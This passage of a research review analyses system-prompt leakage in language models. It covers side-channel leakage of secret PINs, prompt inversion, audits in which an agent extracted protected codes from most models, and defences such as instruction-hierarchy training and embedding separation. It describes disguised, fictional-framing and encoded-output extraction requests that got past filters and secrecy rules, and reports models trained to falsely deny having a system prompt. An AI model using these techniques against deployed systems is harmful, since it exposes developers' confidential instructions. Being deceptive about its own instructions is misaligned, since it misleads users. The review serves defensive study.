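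Suppression doesn't seem to explain these results, because Qwen3-8B gave the PIN at least ten times as often as chance would predict. Before filtering, about 2 percent of the lists contained the exact PIN. Ten random even numbers below 10,000 would include a given even PIN only 0.2 percent of the time and would never include an odd one, and three of the four PINs in that test were odd. A secret can evidently affect unrelated output by making the model more likely to repeat it, as well as by making the model less likely to.

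Stricter wording also had a different effect here, lowering the accuracy of the one-list test. With the standard instruction, the test was 79.2 percent accurate in this run. Accuracy fell to 60.0 percent when the prompt told the model not to let the password affect the numbers, to 50.4 percent when it told the model to act as if there were no password, and to 44.0 percent when it warned of a leakage audit. These instructions target the password's influence, while the long policy in Fairoze and colleagues' test mostly prohibited ways of expressing it. That could explain why the results point in opposite directions, but the models and measurement methods also differed.

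Bhardwaj and colleagues also looked for the PIN in the model's hidden states. A linear classifier applied at the first token of the reply identified the first digit of PINs it had not seen before with 97.8 percent accuracy. Across the four digits, the best classifiers averaged about 80 percent. The hidden states therefore still contained information about the PIN when the model started on the unrelated list.

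They had weaker evidence that these hidden states cause the leak. They calculated the average difference between hidden states with and without a PIN, then added or removed that difference while the model wrote. Adding it raised detection by as much as 80 percentage points, and removing it lowered detection by as much as 50, but the average effect over all PINs, layers and strengths was close to zero. The largest effects were picked out of many trials, so some may be due to chance. However, a real effect confined to a few layers would also average close to zero. Testing the best settings on new PINs would show which explanation is right.

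The method worked less well on other models. It recovered one of six PINs from Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six from OLMo-2-7B, and neither model was good at scoring lists written by Qwen. Fairoze and colleagues' trained decoders, though, transferred partly between commercial models. *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* also reports that a weaker substitute model can help infer hidden context from a stronger model's answers to harmless questions.

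A secret can affect the output only where the model has real choices. When Bhardwaj and colleagues limited the numbers to 1 through 10, the lists were nearly identical and detection fell to chance. In Holtzman and West's experiment, short jokes also revealed nothing, because Opus told the same joke for 11 of the 15 secret words.

### Why whole prompts are different

Recovering a short number depends on conditions that a whole system prompt rarely meets. The decoders in Fairoze and colleagues' test needed to know how many digits to predict. The system prompt also had to single out the value, because a general instruction to be discreet gives the model nothing specific to avoid. Requests for lists of numbers with as many digits as the secret revealed the most. For two-digit secrets, requests for open-ended text revealed almost nothing. Fairoze and colleagues also extracted longer numbers from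 agents by inserting instructions to encode them in the output, but that is deliberate transmission, not evidence of unintended leakage.

A prompt also contains far more information than a PIN. A random four-digit PIN takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, bits to specify. A text takes about log₂ PPL bits per token, where PPL is its perplexity. Liang and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 37.67 for prompts on Llama-2. At that average, a 100-token prompt takes about 520 bits, roughly 40 times as many as the PIN. Nobody can list every possible prompt and score each one, as Bhardwaj and colleagues could in principle do with 10,000 PINs.

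Avoiding words also reveals less when the secret is in ordinary language. A model given the instruction "Always answer in French" can't avoid all of those words without making its replies very odd, and even if it did, their absence wouldn't reveal their order. The instruction is much easier to infer from the replies being in French.

The closest test of ordinary text, by Fairoze and colleagues, used stored facts about a user, such as a health condition. They trained a decoder to read routine writing by Opus, such as emails, and tell whether a particular fact was in the model's context. It detected 64 percent of the facts that were present but gave false alarms for 32 percent of those that were absent. A language model that looked for open mentions did worse, detecting 8 percent with 2 percent false alarms. But the decoder only had to answer yes or no about 15 facts from a single user's profile,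 which is much easier than reconstructing unknown text.

Other researchers try to reconstruct whole prompts from ordinary replies. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov trained a model to do this in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024). Ye, Hu and colleagues later tested that method in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) on 500 synthetic system prompts, using replies to eight questions for each. The reconstructions had an average semantic similarity of 0.91 to the originals, but none matched exactly. Such reconstruction is closer to functional leakage than to exact leakage, and it works mainly because a model that follows its instructions reveals them in its replies.

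## Model size and capability

Larger language models are better at copying their system prompts, but often also better at obeying instructions to keep them secret. Leakage rose with size in Pythia, a series of models that differ only in size and were not trained to follow instructions. Among models trained to follow instructions, the kind of training seems to matter at least as much as size. A November 2026 audit obtained a protected code from 296 of 363 catalogued models, while many of the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withheld it. Greater capability therefore seems able to raise or lower leakage, depending on the model's training and the request.

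### The Pythia series

Liang and colleagues found that average leak rates rose with model size across the Pythia series, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and that results varied more for the larger models.

They take high variance in large models as a sign of sensitivity to the prompt and the request. But some of the increase is arithmetic, because a model that almost never leaks has little room to vary. If a leak rate averages m across requests, its standard deviation can't exceed √(m(1 − m)), which is 10 percentage points for an average of 1 percent and 46 points for an average of 30 percent.

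The explanation Liang and colleagues offer for the rise itself is that larger models retain the prompt better and that extraction depends on following instructions. These are separate abilities, and a leak needs both:

Pr(leak) = Pr(model starts reciting) × Pr(copy is good enough, once it starts)

Size could raise either factor, and even a small gain in copying accuracy makes a perfect copy of a long prompt much more likely.

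Pythia mostly tests the copying factor, because its models were trained only to predict the next token and so treat a request as text to continue. A larger model may predict more reliably that a repetition comes next, but none of them was trained to refuse or to give a developer's instructions priority over a user's. This lack of instruction training may also be why disguised requests worked only slightly better than direct ones on Pythia.

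### Eleven models from 2023

Zhang and colleagues tested 11 instruction-trained models, also without a secrecy instruction. The table gives average leak rates over their three datasets:

| Model | Parameters | Exact criterion | Approximate criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 7 billion | 48.7% | 67.9% |
| Vicuna 1.3 | 7 billion | 68.0% | 94.5% |
| Vicuna 1.3 | 13 billion | 74.1% | 93.3% |
| Vicuna 1.3 | 33 billion | 69.0% | 93.5% |
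| Vicuna 1.5 | 7 billion | 53.8% | 83.5% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 13 billion | 42.5% | 94.2% |
| Llama-2-chat | 7 billion | 44.6% | 87.0% |
| Llama-2-chat | 13 billion | 51.5% | 92.3% |
| Llama-2-chat | 70 billion | 59.6% | 95.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | unpublished | 46.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | unpublished | 63.3% | 86.0% |

Only Llama-2-chat leaked more with each increase in size by both criteria. Most of its increase in exact copies came from the detailed role-play prompts, where the rate rose from 14.4 percent for the smallest model to 47.7 percent for the largest. For brief task instructions, it rose only from 84.0 to 88.0 percent. We would expect this if size mainly improves copying, because longer copies are more likely to contain small errors. But Vicuna 1.3 showed almost no trend, and the larger Vicuna 1.5 made fewer exact copies than the smaller one.

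Differences in training had at least as large an effect as model size. Alpaca-7B and Vicuna 1.3-7B both started from LLaMA, an earlier model from Meta. Alpaca was trained on 52,000 instructions and answers generated by GPT-3, while Vicuna was trained for conversation. By the approximate criterion, Vicuna's leak rate was 27 points higher than Alpaca's. A tenfold increase in the size of Llama-2-chat added only 8 points, although rates above 90 percent leave little room to rise further.

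Other models of the same size also differed widely. Liang and colleagues sent disguised requests to models with about seven billion parameters and measured leak rates, at 100 percent similarity, of 37 percent for Llama-2, 19 percent for Mistral, 12 percent for Qwen and 1 percent for Vicuna 1.5. The rate for GPT-4 was 65 percent in its March 2023 version and 24 percent in its June version. The researchers conclude that larger models leak more, but the June version of GPT-4 leaked less than Llama-2-7B.

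Zhang and colleagues also compared leakage with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The correlation was 0.28, so MMLU scores account for about 8 percent of the variation in leakage between models. With 11 models, even a correlation of 0.5 could easily be due to chance.

They cite GPT-4 as an exception because it leaked less overall than the weaker GPT-3.5. That is true by the approximate criterion, but only because of the dataset of brief task instructions, where GPT-4 leaked 76.2 percent and GPT-3.5 leaked 95.8 percent. GPT-4 leaked more on the other two datasets. To save money, the researchers also sent GPT-4 only their 15 most effective requests instead of all 105. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 protected its prompt better.

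A test with an output filter shows more clearly how capability can help a model leak its prompt. Zhang and colleagues blocked any reply that repeated five consecutive words of the prompt, then asked models to alter the text in a way the researchers could reverse. By the approximate criterion, Alpaca-7B leaked almost nothing, Vicuna 1.3-33B leaked 35 percent of prompts and Llama-2-chat-70B leaked 72 percent. Alpaca had leaked 68 percent without the filter, so it probably lacked the skill to make the alterations, though the models also differ in training. None of the three could reliably use a simple cipher.

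### Size with a secrecy rule in place

These comparisons don't show whether larger models are better at keeping a secret when told to. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (Sam, Robey and colleagues, 2025) tested this using 500 scenarios written with GPT-4o's help. Each system prompt contained a password and confidential information, and told the model to reveal the information only to users who supplied the password. The models also saw an example of correct behaviour.

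The table gives the share of unauthorised requests that led a model to reveal the password, the information or both. The template request presented the conversation as fictional and denied that the access rule existed. For the last column, the researchers used requests that another language model had revised with Llama-3 8B as the target, and reused them on the other models.

| Model | Direct request | Template request | Revised requests |
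|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 3B | 12.4% | 63.8% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.6% | 49.4% | 8.0% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 36.6% | 77.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 14.2% | 88.2% | 69.8% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 5.6% | 85.0% | 24.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 12.2% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 59.6% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |

The larger Llama and Qwen models leaked much less than the smaller ones in response to direct requests. This may be partly because they understood the task better. The smallest Qwen model revealed the password in 36.0 percent of cases but the information it protected in only 1.6 percent. It may often have mentioned the password while explaining that the user needed one.

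The advantage of size did not hold consistently for other requests. With the template, the two larger Qwen models leaked slightly more than the smallest. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked nearly five times as often as the cheaper Flash-Lite with the template, but much less with the revised requests.

GPT-4o leaked nothing in response to the template. But when users included the correct password in the same template, it gave only 37.8 percent of them the information they were entitled to. Some of its protection therefore came from refusing requests that looked manipulative, even from users who had permission.

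### The Nevan audit

The widest test of current models is Nevan, an audit that Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) report in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*. They took 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. The system prompt contained a random 16-character code and told the model never to reveal it in any form, including translation. An AI agent steered by a human researcher tried to obtain the code, and only an exact copy in a reply counted as a capture.

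The agent captured the code from 296 of the 363 models. Another 50 gave usable replies but never the exact code, and the researchers discarded 17 that they could not test, for example because the model produced only audio. The agent also captured the code from four models released after the researchers had fixed the list on 6 October, for a total of 300 captures. Of these, 170 involved a language other than English, including 119 in French. The researchers tried French first and took each model off the list once it had disclosed the code, so the high count for French is not evidence that it works best.

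Most of the 50 models that withheld the code came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They included recent releases such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. All the Claude Opus versions tested from 4.1 to 4.8 revealed the code, whereas Opus 5 and 5.5 did not. The pattern was less consistent at OpenAI, where GPT-5 withheld the code but the later GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 revealed it.

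Model size alone doesn't explain which models disclosed the code. A Llama model with one billion parameters disclosed it, as did a Qwen model whose name indicates 2.4 trillion, but Meta's 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer did not. Even a small model can copy 16 characters, so the audit probably measures models' tendency to comply more than their accuracy in copying.

The code was disclosed by 296 of the 363 models, or 82 percent, which rises to 86 percent without the discarded models. Serpa and colleagues state that this is not an estimate for language models in general. The catalogue contains many versions of the same models, as well as routers, which pass a user's message to another model. Each capture also shows only that one conversation succeeded. A model that leaks the code to one request in a hundred has a 63 percent chance of disclosing it at least once in 100 independent attempts,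 so it could be counted among the 296 along with a model that leaks it to every second request.

The number of attempts also differed greatly between models. Standard requests in the first sweeps obtained the code from 234 models, and those models then left the list. Near the end, the researcher steered the agent through about 2,700 conversations with 68 models and captured one more code. The 50 remaining models had not leaked the code in response to the kinds of request that worked on the others. This suggests that they protect such codes better, but it doesn't show that they are secure. A model that leaks in 6 percent of independent attempts would still have about a 5 percent chance of not leaking in 50 attempts.

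The agent adapted its requests to each model, and the researchers did not repeat each request a fixed number of times, so the results don't support a ranking of models within either group. A ranking would require sending every model the same requests the same number of times, without stopping at the first success.

### The 41 models in *Just Ask*

*Just Ask* reports an even higher success rate on a different task. In January 2026, its agent tried to recover the hidden prompts of 41 commercial models, with up to 20 attempts each, and counted all 41 as successes. Closed models needed 4.8 conversation turns on average, open models 2.4, and open models that outside developers had modified 1.3. A single request was enough for 33 of the 41.

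But the researchers did not have the original prompts for most of these models, so they measured consistency by how similar the replies were in meaning. They scored replies to repeated requests of one kind and replies to different kinds of request, then averaged the two scores. They counted an average of 0.7 or more as success. By their own classification, only 2 percent of the recoveries, or one model, contained the prompt's wording. Another 29 percent gave detailed rules, and 68 percent gave little more than the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful and honest.

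A model could produce such a general description from its training, even without a system prompt, and would probably give much the same one each time. A high score would therefore not show that it had leaked anything. A stable answer can also be false. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, and six of those never named the right one.

In tests with known prompts, consistency correlated at 0.94 with similarity to the original. This supports the measure when a prompt exists, but does not show whether it can detect a model describing a prompt that doesn't exist. *Just Ask* acknowledges that consistency shows agreement between attempts, not accuracy. The number of turns is probably more informative than the success rate, and suggests that closed models resist extraction for longer. The researchers attribute this to commercial investment in safety, but they did not separate the effect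 of training from that of size.

### Opposing effects of capability

These results suggest that capability both raises and lowers leakage by acting on different factors in the formula above. It improves copying, and it can make a model more likely to follow whichever instruction it treats as more important. The numbers in this example are invented. A small model that starts reciting in 80 percent of cases and copies well in 20 percent of those leaks 16 percent of the time. A large model that starts in 90 percent of cases and copies well in 99 percent of those leaks 89 percent of the time. If a secrecy instruction lowers the large model's chance of starting to 2 percent, it leaks 2 percent of the time. If a disguised request then raises that chance to 60 percent, the leak rate rises to 59 percent.

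Size alone does not protect a prompt. Das and colleagues found that very large models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 are also significantly vulnerable to extraction. Larger models also do not automatically give the developer's instructions priority. Developers can train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system instructions outrank user instructions when the two conflict. *IHEval* (2025) reports that larger models in a family handled such conflicts better, but that in most families performance improved less with size when instructions conflicted than when they did not.

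*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that the system prompt's influence grew with size within Google's Gemma-4 family. But across the eight models tested, some favoured the system, some favoured the user, and others favoured neither. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 configurations of current models, which obeyed the system over the user in 84.6 percent of conflicts on average. Overall scores, which also cover conflicts between users and tool output, ranged from 32.9 to 97.8 percent. These results are indirect evidence about secrecy, because many of the conflicts concern other matters, such as formatting.

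More capable models may also leak more in ways that involve no recitation. In Holtzman and West's story test, Llama models with three and eight billion parameters gave no detectable sign of the secret word, but for a 70-billion-parameter model, the reader picked the right one of two stories 84 percent of the time. In the Gemma 3 family, accuracy rose from 59 percent at four billion parameters to 83–84 percent at 12 and 27 billion. The same model wrote and read the stories by default, so the small models may simply have been poor readers. In Fairoze and colleagues' tests with secret numbers, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast gave away much less than most larger models.

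To measure the two effects separately, researchers could train one family of models at several sizes on the same instruction data. They would then send each model the same direct and disguised requests, with and without a secrecy instruction, and record how often it starts reciting its system prompt and how accurately it copies the text once it starts.

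## Training to follow and rank instructions

Training can make prompt leakage more or less likely. Instruction tuning teaches a model to do what a message asks, so it is more likely to reveal the system prompt when a user asks for it. Safety training can teach it to refuse. The instruction hierarchy gives it a general reason to refuse, because a system instruction to keep the prompt secret outranks a user's request to see it. In OpenAI's own tests, hierarchy training greatly reduced leakage, but people who kept trying still sometimes succeeded. The remaining failures may occur because models infer the source of a message from its style, or because they have no built-in separation between instructions and data.

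### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning alone does not determine which of two conflicting instructions a model will follow. It may make a model better at following either "keep this secret" or "repeat this." For example, the OLMo-3 models revealed more about a secret number after supervised fine-tuning, though not by reciting it.

A model can also appear to resist extraction because it follows instructions poorly. In *Instructional Segment Embedding*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on three collections of conversations, using a method that marks the source of each token. Only one collection included examples of refusing to reveal the system prompt, but in one test the version trained on general conversations alone resisted extraction best. That version also scored about 20 percent lower than the other two on a general test of answer quality. When a request misled it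 into reciting the prompt, it sometimes produced too little of the text to count as a leak.

### Ten models under direct and disguised requests

Liang and colleagues compared direct and disguised requests on ten models. They added no secrecy instruction, although some of the prompts from leaked GPTs may have contained one. These were the average leak rates:

| Model | 100% similarity, direct | 100% similarity, disguised | 12-token fragment, direct | 12-token fragment, disguised |
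|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 2% | 37% | 3% | 48% |
| Qwen-7B-chat | 0% | 12% | 0% | 17% |
| Vicuna-7B 1.5 | 1% | 1% | 10% | 34% |
| Phi-1.5B | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | 1% | 19% | 1% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 54% | 56% | 15% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | 36% | 30% | 6% | 21% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 79% | 65% | 3% | 7% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 35% | 24% | 1% | 5% |
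| GPT-4-turbo | 45% | 48% | 10% | 32% |

Liang and colleagues say that earlier models such as GPT-3.5 respond almost equally to open and disguised requests for their prompts, while newer models such as GPT-4-turbo are consistently weaker against disguised requests. They infer that developers had begun training models to keep prompts secret, but that the training worked mainly against open requests.

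The figures at 100 percent similarity don't support this. GPT-4-turbo leaked 3 points more when the request was disguised, which is less than the standard deviation of either result (7 and 11 points). The other two versions of GPT-4 and the newer GPT-3.5 leaked less when the request was disguised, while the older GPT-3.5 leaked slightly more.

The other measures give the claim a little more support. GPT-4-turbo leaked more to disguised requests than to open ones on all eight of the paper's measures, and its leak rate for 12-token fragments tripled. But the June version of GPT-3.5 also leaked more on all eight, and its 12-token rate doubled. GPT-4-turbo also reached 100 percent similarity for 45 percent of prompts when users asked openly, so it showed little sign of having been trained to keep its prompt secret.

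Llama-2 fits the proposed pattern much better, rising from 2 percent for direct requests to 37 percent for disguised ones, but the low rate for direct requests may not come from refusals. Direct requests obtained a 3-token fragment from 44 percent of the prompts, but a 12-token fragment from only 3 percent. Some of the short matches could be common phrases, but we would also expect this gap if the model often paraphrased its instructions. The disguised requests asked for repetition in some form, so they may have obtained better copies because they specified the task more precisely. Testing direct requests that ask for the exact wording would separate the effect of disguise from that of precision.

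Liang and colleagues also conclude that safety training fails to protect prompts, because the GPT models leaked more than the open ones. That may have been true of training in 2023. But a model doesn't break any rule by repeating its prompt if it wasn't told to keep the prompt secret.

### How hierarchy training works

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, argued that many attacks succeed because models give a developer's text and a stranger's text the same priority. They proposed ranking system messages first, then user messages, then tool outputs, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to apply this ranking.

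The training data contains both compatible and conflicting instructions. To create compatible ones, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them at different levels of the hierarchy. The model learned to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When instructions conflicted, it generally learned to answer as if it had not seen the lower-ranking instruction, or to refuse if it could not otherwise proceed.

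In one training example of conflicting instructions, the system message describes the model's tools, and the user asks the model for its full instructions verbatim. The target reply is a short refusal. The researchers also wanted users to be able to learn basic facts about the prompt, so they trained the model to answer questions such as whether it could use a web browser.

They produced the refusals by having a model act as if it couldn't see the system message. Some of the answers are false. In one example, a user asks about the first message in the conversation, and the model is trained to reply that the user's own message is the first. A model trained this way may deny having a system prompt, so its denial is poor evidence that there isn't one.

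Wallace and colleagues report that the training improved defence against system prompt extraction by 63 percent over a model with similar training but no hierarchy examples. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained more than half of the words in the prompt, so the test could miss a translated or encoded copy. The training also helped protect passwords in the system prompt, even though the training data contained no attempts to extract them.

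The training worked much better than a system message that explained the hierarchy and told the model to keep its instructions confidential. Its main drawback was that the trained model refused more harmless questions about its system prompt than the comparison model did, even though its training included examples of answering them.

### When the hierarchy permits disclosure

OpenAI now trains its models to give system messages the highest priority, followed by developer messages, user messages, and tool output. System messages carry OpenAI's own rules, and an outside developer's hidden instructions usually go in the developer message.

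In a 2026 paper from OpenAI, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking in terms of sets of acceptable replies. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that would satisfy the i-th role, starting with the highest. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one reply belongs to both sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

Suppose the hidden prompt is "You are a cooking assistant. Always answer in French", and a user asks what the instructions are. Giving the instructions in French satisfies both the developer and the user, so under this definition the model should do so. If the developer adds "Never reveal these instructions", no reply can satisfy both, and the model should ignore the user's request.

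The ranking alone therefore protects a prompt only if someone with higher priority has asked for secrecy. Guo and colleagues likewise describe using the ranking against extraction by instructing the model never to output its prompt. Wallace and colleagues went further and trained their model to refuse any explicit request for the system message, and the system message in their printed example includes no request for secrecy. Two models could therefore both follow the hierarchy well but differ in what they reveal by default.

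When a system prompt doesn't ask for secrecy, a high leak rate may show only that the model is obedient and that its developer hasn't taught it to treat prompts as private by default. When the prompt does ask for secrecy, as in the Nevan audit's test of 363 models, a leak means that the model put a user's request ahead of the secrecy instruction.

### OpenAI's tests of secrecy

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes two tests of the hierarchy. One checks whether a malicious user can extract a secret that the model was told not to reveal, and the other checks whether a user can make the model say "access granted" without meeting a secret condition. OpenAI reported that performance had declined for gpt-5-main, the fast model that answered most questions, and promised a fix.

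The extraction test checks only whether a model reveals a secret in its prompt, so a model could pass while reciting everything else. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists evaluations for jailbreaks and prompt injection. The GPT-5 card defines jailbreaks as attempts to produce content that the model should refuse to write, and prompt injections as instructions hidden in material such as web pages. Good scores on either would not show that a model keeps its system prompt secret from its users.

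Guo and colleagues give more detailed results for GPT-5-Mini, before and after additional hierarchy training. During this training, another model without safety guardrails wrote user messages designed to break a rule, tried them on GPT-5-Mini and revised them. A short computer program then checked whether GPT-5-Mini's replies followed the higher-ranking instruction. Some tasks involved protecting a PIN, a password or the system message itself. Others involved rules such as avoiding certain words. The table gives the share of correct replies on tests related to secrecy:

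| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Password in the system message | 99% | 99% |
| Password in the developer message | 98% | 100% |
| Secret answer to a maths question, system message | 96% | 99% |
| Secret answer to a maths question, developer message | 97% | 99% |
| Attacks from the Tensor Trust game, system message | 86% | 94% |
| Attacks from the Tensor Trust game, developer message | 76% | 91% |
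| Training-type tasks where the user's request was allowed | 79% | 100% |
| Tensor Trust tasks where the user's request was allowed | 91% | 90% |

The last two rows check for excessive refusal. The training data included passwords that the prompt described as not confidential, and refusing to reveal one counted as a mistake. A model trained without these tasks had slightly higher average robustness (95.7 percent against 94.1), but scored 83.1 percent on the refusal tests instead of 95.0. A developer who measured only leakage would therefore have preferred the model that refused too much.

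The password test left little room for improvement because GPT-5-Mini already passed almost every time. People who could revise their messages broke the model's rules much more often than the test's fixed attacks did. Guo and colleagues recruited 127 workers and offered a bounty, usually $510, to be split among those who broke a given rule on a given model. The workers succeeded in 36.2 percent of their tasks against the original model and 11.7 percent against the retrained one. When the same model also checked each reply, this fell to 7.1 percent. These figures cover all 19 kinds of task, so they are not leak rates. But they show that a fixed set of attacks can make a model look safer than it is.

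After retraining, the success rate per attempt fell from 1.5 to 0.4 percent. But an automated attacker that learned from its results still became steadily more successful.

Adding text to the prompt helped less after the training. Repeating the higher-ranking instruction after the user's message made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust, with a slight loss of general ability. For the retrained model, such additions brought at most small gains in robustness and a larger loss of general ability, and some reduced robustness as well.

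### Judging the speaker by style

One possible reason for the remaining failures is that models do not reliably track who wrote what. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer the speaker from how a text sounds, and that this inference often overrides the role labels in the chat template.

They tested this with classifiers that read a model's hidden states. They put the same passages of ordinary web text under each of five role labels and trained the classifiers to identify the label. Since the passages were the same, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the labels. The researchers then relabelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output and applied the classifiers to them. Across four models, the classifiers still gave an average probability of 76 to 88 percent that the text came from a user, and never more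 than 20 percent that it came from a tool.

The effect also predicted how often attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, a web page contained a command that the agent should have ignored. The command succeeded 2 percent of the time in the group that the classifier rated least like user text, and 70 percent in the group it rated most like user text. In a separate experiment with a different attack, removing the imitated style while keeping the argument reduced success from 61 to 10 percent. This suggests that style has a causal effect, although the new wording may also have been less persuasive for other reasons.

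Role confusion could cause prompt leakage in at least two ways. A user might gain a developer's authority by writing like one, or the model might stop treating the secrecy instruction as system text. Ye and colleagues have some evidence relevant to the second possibility. Their classifiers were less likely to classify text as part of the system prompt the later it appeared, and inserting more system labels did not help. A secrecy instruction near the end of a prompt with thousands of words might therefore be less effective than the same sentence at the start. They did not test whether this affects extraction, which could be done by moving the instruction and measuring both the classifier's output and the leak rate.

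The theory can't explain all leakage. Many successful requests don't imitate a developer, and a model that hasn't been told to keep its prompt secret could identify every speaker correctly and still reveal the prompt.

### Separating instructions from data

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, trace the problem to how the model represents its input. A language model turns each token into a vector called an embedding. In an ordinary model, a token has the same embedding whether it is part of an instruction or part of text to be processed. The model has to tell the two apart from context, whereas computers have long kept programs and data in separate areas of memory. To reduce prompt leakage, Liang and colleagues suggested using different types of token for the prompt and the user's input.

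Wu and colleagues had already tried this by adding a learned vector to each embedding, with one vector for system text and others for user text, outside data and the model's own output. For Llama-3-8B, this adds only about 16,000 parameters to the model's eight billion. They tested 15 kinds of extraction request on system prompts from Zhang and colleagues' datasets, and counted a reply as a leak only if it contained most of the prompt. With each of the three sets of training data, the vectors raised the share of failed extraction attempts by at least 10 percentage points on average. This was true even for the version trained to refuse such requests, which resisted more than 80 percent of them without the vectors.

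ASIDE instead rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. It splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and changes each pair (x₁, x₂) to (−x₂, x₁). This keeps the vector's length and adds no parameters. Zverev and colleagues trained six models on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. They compared the rotation with Wu and colleagues' added vectors and with ordinary models that had special tokens around instructions and data.

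One of their tests measured leakage directly. The system prompt contained a password and an instruction never to reveal it, and 140 user messages tried to obtain it. The table gives the share of attempts in which the password appeared in the reply:

| Model | Ordinary embeddings | Added vectors | Rotation (ASIDE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44.3% | 51.4% | 48.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 63.1% | 57.1% | 55.2% |
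| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.5% | 60.2% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4% | 61.8% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.5% | 37.6% | 42.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.9% | 48.6% | 36.4% |
| Average | 56.1% | 52.8% | 46.7% |

Rotation made the password leak less often on five of the six models and slightly more often on Llama-2-7B. On average, leakage fell by only 9.4 points. In a separate test of whether models follow instructions without acting on data, rotation improved every model's score, by 12 to 44 points. Better separation of instructions from data therefore did not stop most of the leaks. A lack of separation probably contributes to leakage but does not explain most of it, at least in models without safety training.

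The added vectors helped less here than in Wu and colleagues' own test, perhaps because the two tests define a leak differently. A method that makes the model's copy of a long prompt incomplete would do well if a leak requires most of the text, but it wouldn't help if the model still reveals a one-word password. Zverev and colleagues also found that the added vectors made instructions and data easy to distinguish in the first layer, but this advantage largely disappeared in later layers, while the advantage from rotation lasted.

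ASIDE also suits an email assistant better than a chatbot. Emails are data, and the assistant should never obey them. In the password test, the researchers labelled the user's messages as data too, but a chatbot's users are supposed to give it instructions. A chatbot that protects its system prompt still has to follow most of those instructions and refuse only the ones that conflict with the developer's rules. ASIDE's two categories can't rank the developer's instructions above the user's. Zverev and colleagues suggest that further rotations could represent more levels, but they have not tested this.

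## Deployment settings: sampling, conversation turns and tools

Developers who build on someone else's model can't retrain it, but they can choose how it samples words, how long a conversation may run, which tools it can call and whether it reasons before answering. Random sampling does little to protect a system prompt, and it gives a user who asks again another chance to extract it. A follow-up message can extract far more than the first one, but the main test of this, from 2024, also changed the request between turns, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the extra turn. Tools, structured output and visible reasoning create other ways for the prompt to leak, though most of the evidence on them concerns private records in the model's context rather than the developer's instructions.

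### Temperature and quantization

A language model computes a score zᵢ for every token that could come next. The temperature T determines how closely the choice of token follows those scores:

Pr(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At a temperature (T) of 1, the model samples from its own probabilities. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest score.

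Suppose a model reciting its prompt has only two candidate tokens at each step, and the correct one is ahead by 999 to 1 at a temperature of 1. The model then copies each token correctly with probability 0.999. Changing the temperature to T raises the odds to the power 1/T, so at T = 2 they fall to √999, or about 32 to 1, and the probability falls to 0.969. The chance of a perfect 100-token copy drops from 90 to 4 percent, but any given run of 12 tokens still has a 69 percent chance of being copied correctly. A temperature that high would also make ordinary answers erratic.

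Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding in their main experiments and repeated them at T = 1 on three models. These are the leak rates by their approximate criterion, which requires 90 percent of the prompt's tokens:

| Model | Brief instructions, greedy / T = 1 | Opening messages to ChatGPT, greedy / T = 1 | Role-play prompts, greedy / T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 53.6% / 53.8% | 72.4% / 61.2% | 77.8% / 75.2% |
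| Vicuna 1.3-33B | 97.8% / 92.4% | 85.4% / 73.6% | 97.4% / 96.1% |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 99.8% / 99.6% | 91.8% / 92.0% | 94.1% / 93.5% |

Sampling lowered the rate by 11 or 12 points in two cases and by much less in the others. It may affect individual replies more than this test shows, because each result is the most plausible of up to 105 replies. The paper also reports no exact-match rates at T = 1, where small copying errors would matter more.

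Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, also changes the scores slightly. It could cause copying errors or weaken refusals, but none of these studies compared leakage from the same model at different precisions.

### Repeated attempts

With greedy decoding, a request that fails should fail again if the user repeats it word for word in a new conversation. With sampling, it may succeed the next time. If each attempt leaks with probability p, independently of the others, then

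Pr(at least one leak in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

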